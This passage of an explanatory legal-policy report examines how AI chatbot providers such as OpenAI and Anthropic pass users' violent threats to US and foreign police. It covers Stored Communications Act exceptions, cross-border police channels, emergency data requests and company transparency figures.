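| Data | To the FBI, on the company's initiative | To police in B, on the company's initiative | To police in B with an order under a data-access agreement | To the former boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threat, in full or in summary | Yes, (b)(8) | No | Yes, (b)(9) | No |
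| Name, email address, payment card, IP address and session times | Yes, (c)(4) | Yes, (c)(6) | Yes, (c)(7) | Yes, (c)(6) |
| Months of unrelated conversations | No | No | Only if the order covers them | No |

The gap affects OpenAI's promise, made after Tumbler Ridge, to set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police, because most Canadian users get ChatGPT from the US company. If the SCA covers ChatGPT, OpenAI can give Canadian police account records directly, but an unrequested report of what a user wrote should go to a US agency first.

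### What happens if the provider is wrong

Section 2707 of the SCA lets a user sue a provider that knowingly breaks the ban. Two other provisions protect providers. Under one of them, section 2703(e), nobody can sue a provider for supplying information in line with a warrant, court order, subpoena or "statutory authorization". Congress added "statutory authorization" in 2002, in the same law that introduced the good-faith test for content. The phrase covers a provider that has no judge's order but meets the conditions of the emergency exception.

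Section 2707(e) separately gives a provider a complete defense to civil and criminal claims if it relied in good faith on a warrant, an order or a statutory authorization. This defense can help a company that met the conditions for disclosure imperfectly, while the good-faith test in clause (b)(8) determines whether the company met them at all.

If the reviewer honestly misjudges the man and sends his message to the FBI, the emergency exception covers her company. If she judges him correctly but sends the message straight to the police in country B, she makes a legal mistake, because section 2711(4) does not count foreign police as a governmental entity, whatever she believes about the danger. Her company would have to argue that it relied in good faith on an exception that, on its face, does not apply. It might win some sympathy if it had saved a life, but a lawyer consulted beforehand would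 advise against relying on that.

### Does the SCA cover chatbots?

All of this assumes that the SCA, passed in 1986, covers chatbots, and no court has settled that question. The SCA regulates two kinds of company, and one company can be both. An electronic communication service gives users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". A remote computing service provides the public with "computer storage or processing services".

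Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that chatbots may be both electronic communication services and remote computing services, because they exchange messages with users over the internet and keep a history of them. The article compares chatbots with social networks. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier*, a federal court treated Facebook and MySpace as electronic communication services for unopened messages and as remote computing services for opened ones.

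In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that chatbot users are communicating even though only a computer is at the other end, just as people are when they visit a website. Courts have treated web traffic as electronic communication for more than 20 years, and they have treated search queries and text entered in online forms as content. She considers the chatbot's replies content too. She also quotes a passage by Salgado and Pell that finds support in the statute's legislative history for the view that a prompt needs no second party to count as a communication.

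US investigators have acted as though the SCA applies. In 2025, a suspect in a child exploitation case told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Investigators used that prompt to get a warrant for his identity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The agent's sworn statement cited the SCA. Pfefferkorn takes this as a sign that the government thinks the SCA covers OpenAI, but she acknowledges that the agent may have copied the language from his usual template. Her second example, an FBI warrant for a suspect's prompts to the chatbot Grok, remains under seal, so its legal basis is unknown.

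The best argument against coverage is that the ban protects content on a remote computing service only if the company holds it "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" and has no authority to access it to provide anything else. Chatbot companies often do more with conversations. They may train new models on them, and they have staff read the flagged ones. The ban that applies to communication services might not protect saved chats either, since it covers only backup copies and messages in temporary storage on the way to delivery. A saved chat has already been delivered, and it may be the only copy.

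A California appeals court used similar reasoning about social media in July 2024. Adrian Pina, charged with murdering his brother, wanted his brother's messages from Meta and Snap for his defense. The court held that the SCA does not bind the two companies, because they can look at what their customers store and use it for their own business. According to *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a page on the case by the law firm GMSR, the California Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling in September 2024, and the parties finished their briefs in January 2025. The page listed no decision as of July 2026.

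If that reasoning is right, it probably applies to chatbots too. The monitoring that lets a provider discover a threat would then be one reason the SCA does not cover that provider. A company that never looked at its users' conversations would still be bound by the SCA's ban on disclosure, but it would not discover any threats to report.

Email companies scan messages for spam and viruses, and many online services use customers' data to improve their products. If any such use were enough to remove the SCA's protection, as the appeals court's reading suggests, the Act would protect very little of what people now store online. A narrower reading would treat a chatbot's handling of a prompt, and perhaps the safety checks on it, as part of the "processing" that the user asked for. Training would still be a problem under that reading, so the Act's protection could differ between a free account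 whose chats the company trains on and a business account whose contract forbids it. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, propose that Congress write a new definition of "processing services" to suit modern technology.

The closest thing to a ruling on whether the SCA covers chatbots is Judge Corley's finding, in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, that OpenAI had not shown that the SCA applies to ChatGPT. The finding carries limited weight because she was deciding only whether to seal the chat logs, and OpenAI had to justify the secrecy. She could reject its argument without holding that the SCA never covers a chatbot.

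Other courts in 2026 decided disputes about chat logs without resolving the point. In April, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give an alleged stalker's chat logs to the lawyers of the woman suing the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Unless the alleged stalker consented, that order is hard to reconcile with the SCA, which has no exception for private lawsuits. In June, a New York judge blocked a subpoena for another user's ChatGPT records because they were legal work product, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

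### What follows if it does not

If courts decide that the SCA does not cover chatbots, the gap for foreign police disappears. The SCA would no longer stop the reviewer from calling the station in country B, reading out the message and then warning the boss.

American providers now have a legal reason to refuse a foreign government's demand for a critic's messages, and chatbot companies would lose it. Yamada makes this point about the California ruling in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications*, on behalf of a coalition that includes groups from Pakistan and India. He adds that the ruling seriously endangers people under authoritarian governments who count on US platforms to protect them from persecution.

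A provider outside the SCA would also lose the defenses that the statute gives companies acting under it, so it would face ordinary claims for breach of contract or invasion of privacy if it reported the wrong person. The effects could also spread beyond the United States, because the definitions of the two kinds of service still shape the CLOUD Act and international agreements on police access to data, including the United Nations convention on cybercrime (Pervaiz, 2026).

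American police would probably still need a warrant to compel a provider to disclose a conversation, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had carried out a search when they obtained a Google user's location history. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) argue in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that the same principle protects chat logs, though they accept that *Chatrie* alone does not establish this. But the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so it would not normally stop a company from volunteering a user's messages.

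Until a higher court decides, the cautious choice for a US provider is to report threats to a US agency. If the SCA applies, it permits this when the provider honestly believes there is an emergency, and if it doesn't apply, it can't prohibit the disclosure. Sending a message directly to foreign police may violate the SCA, depending on how the courts rule.

### The attorney general's annual report

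Since 2006, section 2702(d) has required the attorney general to report every year to the House and Senate judiciary committees. The report must give the number of accounts for which providers disclosed content to the Justice Department under the emergency exception. Congress added a count for account records in 2015. The attorney general must also summarize the basis for content disclosures in investigations that the department closed without criminal charges.

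Those summaries could be valuable evidence about false alarms. But a case that ends without charges isn't necessarily a false alarm, because police may have prevented the harm or gotten someone medical help.

The attorney general's report to Congress covers only disclosures to the Justice Department, which includes the FBI. It omits disclosures to sheriffs, city police and other federal departments. The clause does not require the attorney general to name the providers, distinguish chatbot companies from phone companies, state how often the department passed the data to another country, or publish the report.

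The attorney general's count should include referrals, because clause (d) covers every emergency disclosure to the department, whether or not anyone asked for it. If the SCA covers ChatGPT, the 2026 count should include Darren Zhou's ChatGPT account, which OpenAI reported to the FBI. Otherwise, clause (d) does not require the attorney general to count it.

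## How a report travels from the provider to local police abroad

After a US provider sends a threat to the FBI, someone still has to get it to police in the user's country, and those police have to find out where the user lives. The whole process took about eight days in the case of a man in South Korea who threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters.

### From Claude to a flat in Namyangju

On the afternoon of Tuesday 24 November 2026, a man in his 40s in Namyangju, a city near Seoul, lost patience with Claude's answers. According to 김, the man wrote that he would come to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up, and that he would send explosives as freight. It was then between Monday evening and about 1 a.m. on Tuesday in California, where Anthropic is based.

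*Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude prompt* (Moon, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic reported the messages and the user's information to the FBI, which asked South Korea's National Police Agency for help. Korean police traced the user's IP address to identify him and find his home. Officers from the Namyangju Nambu station searched it for explosives, with a tactical unit on standby, and found none. The man reportedly told them he had been swearing at the AI as a joke.

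| Step | When it happened |
|---|---|
| The man types the threat | Afternoon of 24 November |
| Anthropic reports him to the FBI | "Immediately", with no date or hour given |
| The FBI asks the National Police Agency for help | Not public |
| Korean police match the IP address to a person and a home | Not public |
| The Namyangju station gets the case | Not public |
| Officers arrive at the flat | About 11 a.m. on 2 December |

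The visit came 185 to 191 hours after the message, depending on when in the afternoon he wrote it. That is about ten times as long as the police would have in the case of the man with the knife. If Anthropic did report him at once, nearly all of the delay was at the FBI and the Korean police, but the public record does not show how much was at each. Thanksgiving and a weekend fell in that period and may have slowed the American side.

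Police can probably move faster than this when they have to. The man was about 9,000 kilometers from the building he threatened, so police had more time than they would with someone planning a knife attack nearby. But *AI에 장난으로 "본사 폭파" 욕했더니* (2026), a Korean news report from 이데일리, says the FBI treated the message as a real threat, and the Korean police still thought a tactical unit was worth having on the eighth day. If they believed he might have explosives at home, his neighbors had been at risk for a week.

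News reports disagree about what happened at the flat. Moon describes a visit. *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in New Vision, calls it a raid and says the tactical unit went to the scene. AFP's French report in Noovo Info, *Menaces contre Anthropic* (2026), uses the verb *perquisitionner*, which usually means to formally search someone's premises. None of these reports mentions a warrant or the man's consent. "Visit" may be too mild, since officers checked the inside of his home, but there is no sign that they forced their way in.

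The reports also differ on whether the case is over. AFP reported that police closed it. Moon quotes an officer as saying police had "ended the investigation at the scene", but adds that they had not formally booked the man and were still considering whether he could face charges. Two days after the visit, 林 and 杨 (2026) cited the Korean broadcaster MBC for the same point in *惊动FBI！韩国男子对AI扬言“炸Anthropic总部”，韩警方上门排查*. Police most likely closed the emergency call and left the question of charges open.

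That question is difficult because the man typed his threat to a chatbot and published nothing. South Korea created a crime of public intimidation in 2025 after a series of online murder threats, but it covers only threats made publicly. Prosecutors could consider other offenses, such as ordinary intimidation, but they might have to show that the threat reached a person it was meant to frighten.

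### Channels between police forces

林 and 杨 report that the FBI contacted the Korean police through an international cooperation mechanism. They don't say which one, and several were available to the FBI.

The FBI could have asked one of its own agents in Seoul to make the call. It stations agents, called legal attachés, at more than 60 US embassies and consulates, and together they cover about 180 countries. They have no police powers abroad, but they know which local unit handles threats, can telephone it at night and can explain how seriously the FBI takes a message. They can pass on the conversation as well as the account records. This channel probably works best in countries whose police already cooperate closely with the United States.

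Interpol, the international police organization, connects the police of 196 countries. Each country has a national central bureau, which can send messages to any other bureau over a secure network at any hour. The American bureau is part of the Justice Department, and the Korean one is part of the National Police Agency. A bureau can send a name, a photograph, an IP address or the text of a threat, and it can choose which countries receive the message. Interpol also issues orange notices, which warn many countries about a serious and imminent danger. An orange notice is better suited to a parcel bomb whose destination is unknown than to one man at a known address.

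A provider can't send a message through Interpol's network itself, so it has to persuade its own country's police to send one. Interpol's constitution forbids the organization to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters. That rule doesn't block a message about a planned stabbing, but it should stop a government from using the network to get an opposition leader's conversations.

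Europol serves the member states of the European Union and has no power to arrest anyone. Its secure messaging system connects their police forces with each other and with partner countries, including the United States. Since a 2022 change to its regulation, Europol has had wider powers to accept personal data directly from a company, work out which countries the data concerns and forward it to them. A provider can therefore write to Europol without going through a police force first, which is unusual among the channels described here.

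The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime with about 80 member countries, sets up a network of contact points that must be available day and night. Under Article 35, a contact point gives technical advice, arranges for data to be preserved, and helps collect evidence and locate suspects. These duties concern criminal investigations and electronic evidence, so the network is most useful when the threat is already a crime. Article 26, which is closer to a referral, lets one country send another information from its own investigation without being asked. The sender can ask for confidentiality or limit how the other country uses the information.

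The Group of Seven (G7), made up of large advanced economies, has a similar network that dates from 1997 and now includes many countries outside the group. Officers use it mainly to have data preserved before a company deletes it. In the case of the man with the knife, police in country B could use it to ask the Americans to secure his conversations overnight, but that alone would not let them read the threat.

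None of these channels requires the receiving force to send officers or sets a deadline for doing so. The contact point is usually in a national headquarters, where an officer has to assess the message, perhaps translate it, and pass it to a regional office and then a local station. Police can normally act on the message as a lead, but prosecutors who want to use the conversation at trial may have to obtain it again through a treaty request.

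### OpenAI's contact points in Canada

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers wanted a shorter path for reports. O'Leary promised them direct points of contact, meant to let OpenAI provide information "expeditiously" when it made a referral.

With a standing police contact, the provider's reviewer doesn't have to search for the right station, and police can ask the reviewer what a message means. But if the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers ChatGPT and the conversation has to go through a US agency, Canadian officers might get a name from OpenAI but have to wait for the FBI to tell them what the person wrote.

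Outsiders can't easily tell how well the arrangement works. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many reports crossed a border, how many concerned Canadians, how long they took or whether police found anyone dangerous. The total is still far higher than the number of emergency requests OpenAI receives.

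Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) summarizes British Columbia's lawsuit as showing that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised. This is the province's allegation about the reforms in general, and it isn't evidence that the contact points do not exist.

Contact with the police also does not give the rest of a government access to conversations. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI gave the shooter's second account to the police but, according to the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, refused to share the shooter's chat history with the provincial government.

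### Meta's suicide alerts to police in India

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, already sends urgent warnings directly to police abroad. Since 2022, it has had an arrangement with the police of Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. When Meta finds a post suggesting that someone is about to attempt suicide, it alerts a social media center at the state's police headquarters by phone and email. Staff there find the person's location and send the nearest officers.

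In early 2023, a young man in Ghaziabad, near Delhi, began a suicide attempt during a live broadcast on Instagram. Meta, in the United States, alerted the state police, who reached him in about 15 minutes. By autumn 2025, the force had counted more than 1,000 people saved through Meta's alerts since the start of 2023. Some of them would probably have survived anyway, but the count shows that a foreign force can handle such warnings routinely.

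These alerts are quicker than a referral about a chatbot user for several reasons. The center knows what an alert means and what to do with it. Meta often has a mobile number, which a telephone company can use to find a handset within minutes. The posts are often public, so the SCA's consent exception may let Meta share what the person wrote. Even for a private post, the SCA would let Meta send the police an account name and a phone number.

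Chatbot companies could copy Meta's arrangement fairly easily for users in danger of suicide, because the officer who responds mainly needs to know where to go. They would struggle to do so for users who threaten others, because an officer who arrives at the home of someone planning a shooting also needs to know about the gun, and that information is usually in a private conversation.

Meta's program is also larger than OpenAI's. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that the company had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people worldwide in the previous year, or nearly ten a day.

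### The American clearing house for child-abuse reports

The biggest system for sending online companies' reports to foreign police deals with child sexual abuse. US law requires providers to send these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit. NCMEC works out where the user appears to be, often from an IP address, and makes the report available to police there. The law allows it to send reports to foreign forces that have an established relationship with the FBI, US immigration investigators or Interpol, among others.

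The SCA has specific exceptions that let providers disclose both content and account records in these reports. A provider can therefore send NCMEC a user's messages without deciding whether there is an emergency, and NCMEC can pass them abroad. There is no body comparable to NCMEC for threats of violence.

NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023, and about nine in ten concerned users outside the United States. It marked 63,892 of the reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. The total fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC let companies combine reports about the same widely shared material. OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, far more than the 200 or so referrals it makes each quarter.

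Data on the results of reports is much harder to find than data on their number. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, obtained police figures for 2020, when Ireland received 4,192 reports from NCMEC. Irish police confirmed 852 of them as child sexual abuse material and considered 409 actionable, about one in ten of all the reports received. Others showed adults, showed children playing on a beach, or contained too little information to pursue.

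A similar clearing house for threats would know whom to call in each country, a small AI company could use it as easily as OpenAI could, and it could publish combined figures for all companies. Congress could give it an exception like NCMEC's, which would solve the problem of sending content abroad.

A clearing house for threats would have a harder job than NCMEC. Software can recognize a known abuse image by comparing its digital fingerprint with a list, and possessing such an image is a crime in most countries. Deciding whether a paragraph about attacking a school is a plan or a short story takes judgment and often knowledge of the language, and someone may have to decide within the hour. A clearing house would also add another step before a report reaches local police. It could work if it had staff on duty all night who dealt only with urgent threats, but not if threats joined a queue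 of millions of reports.

### From an IP address to a front door

A referral may give local police little more than an IP address and a time, unless the provider has a phone number or billing address for the user. Officers look up the IP address in a public register to find the internet company that controls it. That company needs the exact time to identify the customer, because many internet companies assign the same IP address to different customers at different times.

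Local law determines how quickly the police can get an answer. South Korean investigators can ask a telecommunications company for a subscriber's name and address without a warrant. The subscriber is told later, under a law changed after a 2022 Constitutional Court ruling. Investigators need a court's permission to get records of when and where someone connected, but in urgent cases they can seek that permission after getting the records. Reports of the Namyangju case do not specify which power the police used.

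Canadian law is stricter. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), Canada's Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a judge's authorization to obtain the name behind an IP address. In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), the Court extended this protection to the IP address itself when police ask a company for it. Police can still act without authorization in an emergency. *Bykovets* concerned a request by police, so it is less clear how the ruling applies when a company like OpenAI sends them an address on its own initiative.

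A slow referral may arrive after the internet company has deleted the connection logs police need to identify the user. South Korea requires companies to keep these logs for three months, so police there could still trace a session from the week before. In Germany, where courts blocked a general duty to keep them, large internet companies have typically held them for about a week, and the government proposed a three-month duty in 2025. A referral that took as long as the Korean one could have arrived too late there.

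A virtual private network (VPN) sends the user's traffic through its own servers, so the AI provider sees the VPN company's IP address instead of the user's. Police who look up that address find a data center, perhaps in a third country, and many VPN companies keep no record of which customer used which server. Officers then have to rely on the user's payment card, phone number, or details in the conversation, such as the name of a gym.

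Mobile networks often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one public IP address at the same time. To identify one customer, the phone company also needs the port number, which distinguishes one connection from another, and the time to the second. If the AI provider did not log the port, the police may get a long list of customers who could have sent the message.

Even a correct match may lead to a whole family or office rather than one person. Officers can also ask about the wrong household if they misread the time. South Korea is nine hours ahead of UTC, the time standard many computer logs use, so a message logged at 15:00 was sent at midnight in Seoul.

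The address may also point to the wrong country even when the user isn't trying to hide. When people travel, their phones often send data through their home network, so a South Korean on holiday in Paris can appear to be in South Korea. If a provider relied on that address, the FBI would alert Korean police, who might find only his parents at home and then have to contact French police. A reviewer can reduce this risk by comparing several sessions and looking for places the user mentions, and can tell the FBI when the clues conflict.

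The man with the knife would be relatively easy to find, because his bank can match the payment card to a name and address. If officers in both countries handled the message overnight and the internet company answered in the morning, police could reach him well before five o'clock. At the pace of the Namyangju case, they would reach his home about a week after the attack.

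## How foreign police ask a provider for data in an emergency

In the version of the case where the software misses the message about the knife, the man's sister calls the police in country B at eleven that evening. He has gone out without saying where. She knows whom he blames for losing his job and that he talks to ChatGPT every night. OpenAI may have a record of his plan and of where he last connected, so the officers ask for both.

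### What the request must contain

An officer sends OpenAI the request through a website run by Kodex, a US company that handles police requests for several technology companies. OpenAI's policy, in force since 1 January 2026, requires every government agency to use this website. Officers have to sign in, so a small station that has never dealt with OpenAI may lose time before it can ask anything. OpenAI also needs to know that the officer is real, because criminals forge these requests.

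An emergency request must contain six things.

| What OpenAI requires | What the officer in country B might write |
|---|---|
| Name and contact details of the officer | Her name, her station and a phone number that someone answers all night |
| The circumstances and nature of the emergency | The sister saw the knife today. He has threatened his former boss and left home at ten. |
| Why there is too little time for legal process | The boss leaves work at five tomorrow, and a treaty request takes months. |
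| The categories of records, stated precisely | Phone number, IP addresses and session times, and any messages about the boss or the knife |
| How the data would avert the emergency | The latest IP address may show where he is, and the messages may show where he plans to wait. |
| The time period | The past seven days |

When police have a warrant or subpoena, OpenAI also asks for the officer's details, the categories of data and the time period. In an emergency request, the three explanations replace the document from a judge or prosecutor.

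Foreign police can easily explain why they don't have time for legal process. An American detective can often reach a judge the same night, so she has to explain why she didn't. Police in country B usually need a treaty request to compel OpenAI's US company, and almost any threat with a date attached will come before that process is finished. The explanation of how the data would help is therefore a better test of a foreign request. "We would like to know more about him" is not enough, and neither is a request for a year of conversations when the danger is tomorrow afternoon.

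Police who use legal process must also identify the account unambiguously. OpenAI's list for emergency requests does not include this requirement, but its staff still need some way to find the man's account, such as the email address his sister uses for him. Sometimes officers have only the text of a chat. If an anonymous user posts a screenshot of a chat about attacking a school, for example, police would have to ask OpenAI who typed the messages.

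Lawyers call this a reverse search. In *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, Abdalla (2026) summarizes a discussion of the practice at the Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, academics and civil society organizations. Participants thought one American reverse search request, in a child abuse case, was properly limited, but Abdalla warns that police could misuse the technique without safeguards. An emergency request has fewer safeguards than that one did, because no judge reviews it before the company searches.

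The amount of data that could be disclosed is also growing. Abdalla notes that AI tools connected to a user's email, workplace messages or browser may have access to private correspondence, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials. A train ticket in a missing man's inbox, for example, could help police find him. But the company can hand over only data that it has kept and can link to him.

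### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI decides each case individually, and its policy sets no deadline for an answer. Its staff must believe that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the data is necessary to prevent the harm. The necessity requirement is OpenAI's own wording and seems slightly stricter than the US statute, under which the emergency must require disclosure "without delay".

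Unlike most people who receive an emergency call, the reviewer can check the officer's story against the man's account. If he wrote about the car park at nine, she has strong confirmation. If he asked only for recipes, she has learned little, since people can plan an attack without telling a chatbot. She may still have good reason to release his latest IP address, because the sister's report of the knife doesn't depend on what he typed.

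OpenAI's policy refers to "user data" and has no separate emergency rule for content. But OpenAI also promises in the policy to follow applicable law. If the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers ChatGPT, OpenAI's US company can send the officer in country B the man's account records but not his messages.

The officer's best approach is probably to ask OpenAI directly for the account records, which she needs to find him, and to ask the FBI to make its own emergency request for the messages and forward them. OpenAI's instructions to police don't mention this option, so an officer unfamiliar with the SCA may ask OpenAI for everything and not know why she received only part of it.

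If OpenAI refuses, she can send a preservation request and start on the legal process.

### Users in Europe

The answer may change if the man lives in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, where OpenAI Ireland provides ChatGPT. Which company holds his data depends on where he lives. If a Canadian resident threatens someone while on holiday in Paris, the US company still holds his data. The same is true of users who live in Britain, which is outside the European Economic Area. Police may not know at first which company to ask, but both use the same portal.

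OpenAI's US and Irish companies apply the same emergency rule, which doesn't distinguish between local and foreign police. For routine requests, the US company accepts a subpoena for account records from American authorities, while the Irish company requires Irish authorities to have an order approved by a judge for any data. Police from other countries must normally ask through their governments, although OpenAI Ireland may accept a foreign order in some cases. A French detective with an order from a French judge could therefore wait much longer for an answer than a colleague with a credible emergency and no order.

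The US Stored Communications Act is less of an obstacle when an Irish company makes the disclosure, although it could still matter if the American parent holds the data. The main law is then the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows a company to use personal data when necessary to protect someone's life. It makes no distinction between messages and account records. These rules suit an emergency request from police in Lyon well.

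If the police are in Montreal, the company also needs a legal ground for sending the data outside Europe. The GDPR has an exception for protecting someone's vital interests, but only if the person whose data it is can't give consent. The exception covers an unconscious hiker but not a man planning a stabbing, who is able to consent even if he refuses. The company might rely on a different exception for important reasons of public interest, or send the data to the Irish police or Europol to pass on. So European law, like American law, can make it easier to help foreign police find someone who is ill or lost than someone who is dangerous.

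### What other companies offer foreign police

Anthropic's published policy is much shorter. It includes the emergency exception but doesn't list what a request must contain or mention police outside the United States. A foreign officer can't tell from it whether her own court's order would count as "valid legal process". The exception also covers "imminent physical harm" without requiring that the injury be serious, so on paper it is broader than OpenAI's. The SCA, where it applies, still requires a danger of serious injury.

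When the data belongs to a business customer, Anthropic also generally asks police to go to that customer first. This is reasonable in a fraud case, but less so in an emergency at midnight, when an officer would have to find someone at the company with access to its Claude account. Because the policy says "generally", Anthropic can skip this step in an emergency, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

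Like OpenAI, Google provides its chatbot through different companies in different regions. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google Ireland provides Gemini in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and Google LLC, the US company, provides it everywhere else. Google's policy on government requests is more explicit than Anthropic's about foreign agencies. Under that policy, Google checks a foreign agency's request to Google LLC against US law, the law of the requesting country, international norms and Google's own policies.

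Meta warns foreign police that they may need a treaty request to obtain the contents of an account, but it accepts emergency requests from police through an online system. Apple has a team on duty around the clock for emergency requests from police anywhere in the world, and states that foreign agencies may make these requests under their local law. US sanctions generally prevent Apple from answering some governments.

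Mistral is based in Paris, so French police can use a domestic order against it, while an American sheriff is a foreign officer who must rely on the company to cooperate voluntarily.

### Whether the user finds out

OpenAI's emergency exception to its rule on notifying users is easy to defend while the danger lasts, because nobody would want the man in the car park to get an email saying the police had asked where he was. It is harder to decide whether OpenAI should tell him the following week.

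OpenAI promises to notify users once the law no longer prohibits it, for instance when a court's secrecy order expires. In an emergency, though, the company rather than a court has usually decided to withhold notice, so the promise doesn't clearly apply. Anthropic also lists emergencies among its exceptions to notice and doesn't promise to notify users later. Google promises to notify the user if it learns that the emergency has passed, but that depends on someone telling Google.

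If police arrest a user, he will probably learn from the case against him where the evidence came from. A user whom police wrongly suspected and quietly ruled out has the most reason to want a notice, because he would not otherwise learn that a company had given his address or conversations to a foreign police force.

### How many requests companies receive

OpenAI's figures start from almost nothing. The table covers four half-years and leaves out the first half of 2025.

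| Period | Emergency requests | Answered with data | Requests of all kinds | Emergency share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 0% |
| July–December 2024 | 1 | 1 | 71 | 1.4% |
| July–December 2025 | 10 | 1 | 309 | 3.2% |
| January–June 2026 | 28 | Not published | 794 | 3.5% |

Requests of all kinds grew about twentyfold in two years. More people were using ChatGPT, and more police officers probably thought to ask for its users' data. A looser rule does not explain the growth in emergency requests, because OpenAI's July 2024 policy already accepted the same kind of emergency (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI gives only the number of requests it received in the first half of 2026, so it is unclear whether the low disclosure rate of late 2025 continued.

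Anthropic received no emergency requests from July 2024 to December 2025. Not counting requests to preserve data, it received one government request of any kind in the second half of 2024, none in the first half of 2025 and 22 in the second half of 2025. Of those 22, Anthropic provided data in response to both requests for content and seven of the 20 for account records. Its transparency page, updated on 23 July 2026, gives figures for banned accounts and child safety reports in the first half of 2026 but not for government requests.

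Older technology companies receive far more emergency requests. Voronoi, a data graphics site, used Meta's figures for the first half of 2025 to put emergency requests at about 46,000 out of 374,516. That is 12 percent, or some 250 a day.

Apple received 3,343 emergency requests in the second half of 2025, about 4 percent of all government requests for its customers' data. Its report breaks the emergency requests down by country and separates those Apple rejected from those that produced no data for other reasons, such as Apple having none to provide.

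| Country | Emergency requests | Rejected or challenged | No data for other reasons | Data provided | Share with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,143 | 115 | 172 | 856 | 75% |
| United Kingdom | 1,009 | 18 | 126 | 865 | 86% |
| Japan | 411 | 17 | 36 | 358 | 87% |
| Canada | 168 | 17 | 20 | 131 | 78% |
| Germany | 135 | 11 | 13 | 111 | 82% |
| Brazil | 85 | 14 | 13 | 58 | 68% |
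| France | 62 | 9 | 7 | 46 | 74% |
| India | 17 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 24% |
| South Korea | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| All countries | 3,343 | 258 | 433 | 2,652 | 79% |

About two-thirds of the requests came from outside the United States. Apple gave data to foreign police in 82 percent of cases and to US agencies in 75 percent. An American company can evidently answer emergency requests from foreign police routinely.

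The likely reason is that the police mostly wanted account records, which an American company may send abroad. Apple describes a typical case as a missing person who may be in danger, and says that officers usually seek details of the person's connections to Apple's services. Police who turn to a chatbot company are more likely to want the text of conversations.

Differences between countries in how often police send emergency requests probably reflect police habits more than danger. British police sent Apple more than four times as many emergency requests per inhabitant as American police did. South Korean police sent four in six months, even though they sent 154 ordinary requests about accounts. Officers who have a routine for emergency requests use it, while officers elsewhere may not think of asking the foreign company at all. Apple turned down 13 of the 17 requests from India, which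 suggests that the route doesn't work equally well for everyone, although 17 requests are too few to show why.

OpenAI disclosed data in one of ten requests, far below Apple's rate of 79 percent. Ten requests are too few to estimate OpenAI's rate precisely, and a true rate as high as about 45 percent would be consistent with them. But chance alone doesn't explain the gap between the companies. If OpenAI had been as likely to provide data as Apple, the probability of it doing so at most once in ten requests would have been less than one in 100,000.

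OpenAI may have been stricter, or officers may have given it email addresses that the suspects never used for ChatGPT. Apple's table suggests the second possibility, since the company rejected or challenged only 258 of the 691 requests that brought police no data. In most of the others, it may have had nothing to give.

### What the figures leave out

The request figures leave out referrals, so they miss cases like one in Brazil. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo state whom police arrested on suspicion of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which forwarded the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. A court released him on 13 August, after 54 days, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay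 away from his son.

The farmer must have been in custody since about 20 June, so OpenAI reported him in the first half of 2026. His messages were sent abroad and led to his arrest, but the case isn't among that period's 28 emergency requests because no police force made a request. His lawyer, who denies his guilt, also complains that OpenAI sent investigators only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Police who file an emergency request can ask for both sides of a conversation, but after a referral they depend on what the company chose to send, at least until they get legal process for the rest.

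OpenAI now contacts police about 14 times as often as police contact it about an emergency, judging by its referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and the rate of requests in the first half of the year. Rijo points out that the company has not published an earlier referral figure for comparison.

OpenAI and Anthropic also don't publish which country each request came from, so OpenAI's 28 emergency requests in early 2026 could all have come from American police, or most could have come from abroad. Apple's table shows that a company can publish the countries without identifying anyone. X, the social network that offers the chatbot Grok, reports requests by country, but its *Information Requests* combines routine and emergency requests, so readers can't tell how many were emergencies.

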